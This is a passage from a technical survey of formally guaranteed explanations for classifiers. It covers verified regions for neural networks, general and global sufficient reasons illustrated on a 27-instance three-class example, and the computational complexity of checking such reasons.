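Kolárik and colleagues found the same effect in trained networks. For heart attack networks with one to four hidden layers, they compared explanations computed with every neuron fixed to its phase for the instance against explanations computed with the solver only trying those phases first. In every case, the region found with fixed phases contained the other. They suggest that fixing the phases leaves simpler conditions, which are easier to generalise. They used a cautious algorithm for this comparison, and with bolder ones, often neither region contained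 the other.

They tested networks with up to 14 hidden layers of 50 neurons on images of digits, traffic signs and everyday objects. The traffic sign and object images had 3,072 inputs each. The 2025 method never finished on networks with more than four hidden layers. Fixing every neuron worked well for traffic signs but ran out of time on some deeper networks for the other images. A compromise was usually the fastest or second-fastest method. It looks for a slightly altered input that the network classifies differently, then fixes every neuron except those whose phase differs between the two inputs.

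The formulas remain large, sometimes taking up megabytes. To make them easier to interpret, Kolárik and colleagues show how far one can darken the pixels of a digit without leaving the region. By this measure, the pixels could change much more under their explanations than under those from VeriX, where only a few isolated pixels could turn black.

### Other guaranteed regions

Methods that produce one range per feature have so far handled only smaller networks. Rocha Filho and colleagues used networks with at most 34 inputs and one hidden layer, which had as many neurons as there were inputs. Their optimisation program needs a yes/no variable for the phase of each neuron, so it also has to handle many combinations of phases.

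Another approach avoids the combinations by replacing each neuron with straight-line bounds. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) uses such bounds to approximate the set of all inputs that lead to a chosen output. In the small network, x₂ − x₁ lies between −4 and 4, so h₂ is at most (x₂ − x₁ + 4)/2. Then h₁ − 4h₂ is at least 4x₁ − 2x₂ − 8, so the class is 1 whenever x₂ ≤ 2x₁ − 4.

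This region covers a quarter of the inputs and does not include the instance. The bounds become exact if the inputs are divided along the line x₁ = x₂, where h₂ changes phase. Every input below the line is in class 1, and an input above it is in class 1 if x₂ ≤ 1.5x₁. *PREMAP* (2024) builds regions from such pieces, each bounded by linear inequalities, and tries to make their total volume as large as possible. These methods describe a class within a chosen part of the input space rather than explain why one instance received its class.

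Many recent methods guarantee the decision only near the instance. *FAME* (2026) looks for a small set of features that, when fixed at their exact values, ensure that small changes to the others cannot alter the class. This gives a box in which some features have a single value and the rest have a short range. In a sufficient reason, by contrast, the features left out can take any value.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) shows how to check such a set. In its example, the input is (0, 1, 1). The last two features stay fixed, and the first can take any value from 0 to 1. One hidden neuron gives the features the weights 2, 2 and 1, so its value lies between 3 and 5. Passing such ranges through the rest of the network shows that the class cannot change. The method saves time by merging neurons into a smaller network with wider ranges. If the class cannot change in the smaller network, it cannot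 change in the original either.

Checking such a guarantee exactly is NP-hard in general, as *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes, but the programs for it have improved quickly. According to *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026), they can now routinely certify that small changes do not alter the decisions of moderately large image networks, though transformers remain difficult. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) explains that a check can return a proof, a counterexample or "inconclusive". To keep the guarantee, a method must treat an inconclusive check as a failure, which can leave unnecessary features in the explanation.

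## A three-class classifier: from one instance to the whole class

A general sufficient reason covers a region around one instance, and the class usually extends further. To describe the whole class, one can collect the reasons of many instances. Ji and Darwiche use a classifier small enough to do this by hand. It has three features, X, Y and Z, with three values each, and sorts the 27 instances into three classes:

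| Class | Class formula | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁₂ + x₃ · y₁ · z₁₃ | 20 |
| 2 | x₃ · z₂ | 3 |
| 3 | x₃ · y₂₃ · z₁₃ | 4 |

### Collecting the reasons

The second term in the formula for class 1 can widen to y₁ · z₁₃, because an instance with Y = y₁ and Z = z₁ or z₃ is in class 1 whatever the value of X. The first term, x₁₂, cannot widen, because adding x₃ would admit every instance. These are the only prime implicants, since any term that allows x₃ lies inside y₁ · z₁₃ and any term that excludes x₃ lies inside x₁₂.

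The term x₁₂ covers 18 instances and y₁ · z₁₃ covers six. Four instances satisfy both, so together they cover 18 + 6 − 4 = 20, the whole class. Neither term's features include the other's, so both are general sufficient reasons wherever they are true:

| Instances of class 1 | Number | General sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ or x₂, without y₁ · z₁₃ | 14 | x₁₂ |
| x₁ or x₂, with y₁ · z₁₃ | 4 | x₁₂ and y₁ · z₁₃ |
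| x₃, with y₁ · z₁₃ | 2 | y₁ · z₁₃ |

An explanation of x₁ · y₁ · z₁ therefore happens to describe all of class 1, while an explanation of any of the 16 instances in the first and last rows misses part of it. Classes 2 and 3 are single boxes, so each has one general sufficient reason, which is the class formula itself. Explaining three well-chosen instances, one from each class, gives four terms that reproduce all 27 decisions. Classical reasons need nine terms: x₁, x₂, y₁ · z₁ and y₁ · z₃ for class 1, x₃ · z₂ for class 2, and all four complete instances for class 3.

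### Why one instance is usually not enough

The tree on age and body mass index is more typical. The reasons for the 42-year-old with a BMI of 28 cover five of the six "yes" cells, and no other patient's reasons cover more. The reason "BMI ≥ 30", for a 16-year-old with a BMI of 32, covers the remaining cell.

All three prime implicants are true of a 42-year-old with a BMI of 32. But "BMI ≥ 30" uses only one feature, so condition 2 removes the other two, which also use age. That leaves three cells instead of five, even though this patient is further from every "no".

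Together, the general sufficient reasons of all the instances in a class always cover the class. Each instance has at least one such reason, because every classical sufficient reason can be widened into a general one. Every instance that satisfies one of these reasons belongs to the class, so joining them all with "or" gives a formula equivalent to the class formula.

The collection can still lack some prime implicants. Suppose X has three values, Y and Z have two, and the class formula is x₁ · y + x₂ · z. The term x₁₂ · y · z is a prime implicant, but every instance it covers also satisfies x₁ · y or x₂ · z, which use fewer features. Condition 2 therefore rejects the term for each of these instances, and they remain covered by the shorter terms.

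A more practical problem is that the list of reasons can be long. The earlier example has two whole numbers from 0 to 10, and the decision is "yes" unless they are equal and above zero. The instance (0, 0) has only two general sufficient reasons, but (3, 7) has 256, and the whole "yes" class has 1,024.

Yet five of these terms are enough to cover all 111 "yes" instances. We can assign each number from 1 to 10 a different pair of terms, because five terms form exactly ten pairs. In each term, the first feature may be 0 or any number whose pair includes that term, and the second may be 0 or any number whose pair doesn't. If an instance has two different nonzero values, some term is in the first value's pair but not in the second's, and that term covers the instance. So a short description of this class exists, but collecting reasons one instance at a time doesn't find it.

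### Why the class formula is a trivial explanation

The class formula describes the class perfectly, but it is the trivial explanation of a single decision that Darwiche wants to exclude.

The instances x₁ · y₂ · z₂ and x₃ · y₁ · z₁, for example, would get the same explanation, although they have no value in common. The first is in class 1 because of its value of X, and the second because of its values of Y and Z. The class formula includes both reasons but doesn't show which one applies to a given instance.

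Darwiche avoids this by requiring every literal to be true of the instance, which leads to the general reason. The general reason is x₁₂ for the first instance and y₁ · z₁₃ for the second. For x₁ · y₁ · z₁ it is x₁₂ + y₁ · z₁₃, which is equivalent to the class formula, so the class formula is sometimes the right answer even for a single decision. Without that requirement, it would be trivial because it would be the answer for the other 16 instances too.

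Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, turn this conflict into a theorem. They consider four properties of a method for explaining decisions:

- It always returns at least one explanation.
- It never returns an empty explanation.
- Each explanation is part of the instance.
- Instances with the same decision get the same explanations.

No method has all four properties. In class 1, a common explanation would have to consist of values that all 20 instances share, and they share none. Allowing sets of values doesn't help, because no literal is true of all 20 either. Amgoud and Cooper regard the fourth property as suitable for explanations of classes. General sufficient reasons lack it, as the three rows of the table above show.

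### Global sufficient reasons for a class

The similar-sounding term "global sufficient reason" does not refer to an instance, and researchers have given it at least three incompatible meanings.

Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro (2026), in *Explaining Classification Through Global Sufficient Reasons and its Complexity*, start from a class c and define a global sufficient reason for c as a condition φ such that every instance satisfying φ is in c. They consider only two-valued features and two classes, but their conditions can compare features with each other. Each condition is a conjunction of statements that two terms are equal or unequal, where a term is a feature, 0 or 1. In their example, a bank is certain to approve a loan if the applicant has stable employment and the features "existing debt" and "good credit history" have the same value, meaning that the applicant has both or neither.

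A condition that no instance satisfies also meets this definition, so they look for maximal reasons. A reason is maximal in one sense if no other global sufficient reason covers all the same instances and more, and in a second sense if none covers a larger number of instances.

The definition has to allow features with three values before it can be applied to the 27 instances, and Calautti and colleagues leave that extension for future work. If each literal may restrict only one feature, the reasons for class 1 that are maximal in the first sense are x₁₂ and y₁ · z₁₃, the same two terms as before. Only x₁₂ is maximal in the second sense. Both terms are reasons for the class under the definition, but only x₁₂ can explain the decision on x₁ · y₂ · z₂.

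Comparisons between features add three more maximal reasons in the first sense. With the values numbered 1 to 3, one of them is

- X ≠ Y, Y ≠ 2 and Z ≠ 2.

It covers eight instances, two more than y₁ · z₁₃, including both members of class 1 with X = 3. It is not a term, because it relates X to Y.

### How hard global sufficient reasons are to check

Calautti and colleagues study three kinds of classifier: perceptrons, which compare one weighted sum with a threshold; decision diagrams that test each feature at most once on any path; and neural networks with ReLU neurons.

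| Question about a condition | Perceptron | Decision diagram | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it guarantee the class? | logarithmic space | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Does it also cover the largest possible number of instances? | logarithmic space | in Π₂ᴾ | in Π₂ᴾ, NP-hard and coNP-hard |
| Does it guarantee the class, with no other reason covering the same instances and more? | in coNP | Π₂ᴾ-complete | Π₂ᴾ-complete |

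Problems solvable in logarithmic space are easy. A problem is in coNP if a counterexample is enough to prove a "no" answer. Π₂ᴾ is on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, as is Cooper and Amgoud's coverage test. The exact difficulty of the three entries that begin with "in Π₂ᴾ" or "in coNP" is still unknown.

For a perceptron, a greedy method finds the size of the largest reason. The earlier neuron outputs 1 when 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C is at least 0.52. In the worst case, A and B are 0 and C is 1, so the sum is −1.05. The method fixes features at their favourable values, from the largest absolute weight to the smallest, until the worst case reaches the threshold. Setting A to 1 raises the worst case to 0.10, and then setting C to 0 raises it to 1.15, which is above the threshold. Only B is left free, and it can take two values, so no global sufficient reason for the output 1 covers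 more than two instances.

The result for decision diagrams is more surprising, because a term is easy to check on such a diagram by following every branch the term allows and seeing whether they all end in the right class. The difficulty comes from conditions that compare features. Such a condition can require several features to be equal, so that they act as copies of one feature. A diagram that tests each copy only once can then represent a formula that uses the same feature many times, and checking such formulas is hard.

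Necessary conditions are much easier to check than sufficient ones. *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* (2025), by the same three researchers, deals with these conditions, which every instance of a class must satisfy. We can check a necessary condition one literal at a time, whereas the literals of a sufficient condition guarantee the class only when taken together. In the 27-instance classifier, x₃ · z₂ is both necessary and sufficient for class 2. The only necessary condition for class 1 is one that is true of all 27 instances.

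### Sets of features instead of conditions

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) gives "global sufficient reason" a second meaning. There it is a set S of features such that, for every instance, fixing the features in S at that instance's values guarantees the classifier's decision on that instance. The set applies to all classes at once and specifies no feature values.

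They prove that a classifier has only one minimal global sufficient reason, although a single decision can have exponentially many minimal reasons. A feature belongs to this set exactly when changing it alone can change some instance's decision. In the 27-instance classifier, all three features belong, including Y and Z, which can both affect the decision when X is x₃. The global sufficient reason is therefore {X, Y, Z}, which does not show how the classes differ.

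For decision trees, finding the smallest such set for the whole classifier is easy, but finding the smallest reason for one decision is NP-complete. For linear models, the task is easy for one decision and coNP-complete for the whole classifier.

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, acknowledge that the strict definition often includes nearly every feature, and relax it with probabilities. Draw an instance x at random, then draw a second instance z that agrees with x on S. The set S is a global δ-sufficient reason if the two get the same decision with probability at least δ:

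𝔼ₓ[Pr_z(f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S)] ≥ δ

The local version uses one given instance instead of averaging over x. Suppose all 27 instances are equally likely. The table gives the probability for the whole classifier and for the single instance x₃ · y₁ · z₁.

| Features in S | Whole classifier | x₃ · y₁ · z₁ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 58.3% | 74.1% |
| Y | 60.5% | 88.9% |
| Z | 62.1% | 77.8% |
| Y, Z | 65.4% | 100% |
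| X | 78.6% | 22.2% |
| X, Y | 85.2% | 66.7% |
| X, Z | 90.1% | 33.3% |
| X, Y, Z | 100% | 100% |

X alone is now a global reason with δ = 75%, and {X, Z} is the reason with δ = 90%. But the average combines very different cases. The decision is certain when X is x₁ or x₂, while two random instances with X = x₃ agree only 36% of the time.

Bassan and colleagues prove that, for every classifier and distribution, adding a feature never lowers the global probability. It can lower the local probability, as when fixing X at x₃ reduces the single instance's probability from 74.1% to 22.2% because most instances with x₃ are in other classes.

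Whether the simple method of dropping features one at a time works depends on this difference. For the single instance with δ = 70%, attempts to drop Z and then Y fail, and dropping X then succeeds. This leaves {Y, Z}, although the empty set would have been enough. This cannot happen in the global case, because a feature that is needed in a larger set is still needed in a smaller one. Bassan and colleagues use this property to find minimal global sets in polynomial time for decision trees, and for any model if a fixed dataset supplies the distribution. The local problem is NP-hard even for decision trees.

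They also prove that a feature adds more to a large set than to a small one. Here Y adds 2.2 percentage points to the empty set but 9.9 to {X, Z}. With a fixed dataset, this property lets them approximate the smallest global set to within a constant factor, and they show that no such guarantee is possible for single decisions.

These results are theoretical. *On the Computational Tractability of Probabilistic Global and Local Sufficient Explanation* (Yang, 2026) is a two-page research plan with no experimental results. Yang plans to test the idea on decision trees and on circuit-based models, which compute probabilities through networks of sums and products.

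### Reasons against a class

Amgoud and Cooper use the name in a third sense. Their global sufficient reason is a set of feature values whose presence guarantees that an instance is *not* in a given class. They abbreviate it to GSR, as Ji and Darwiche do for general sufficient reasons, so GSR can refer to opposite guarantees.

The shortest such reasons for ruling out class 1 are x₃ · y₂, x₃ · y₃ and x₃ · z₂. The first doesn't determine whether the instance is in class 2 or class 3. The definition doesn't require reasons to be minimal, so the seven complete instances outside class 1 also count, for a total of ten.

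Their global necessary reasons are sets of values that every instance of a class has. Class 2 has three: x₃, z₂ and the two together. Class 3 has only one, x₃. All instances of class 3 also have y₂ or y₃, and z₁ or z₃, but these reasons cannot express either fact because they can include only one value per feature.
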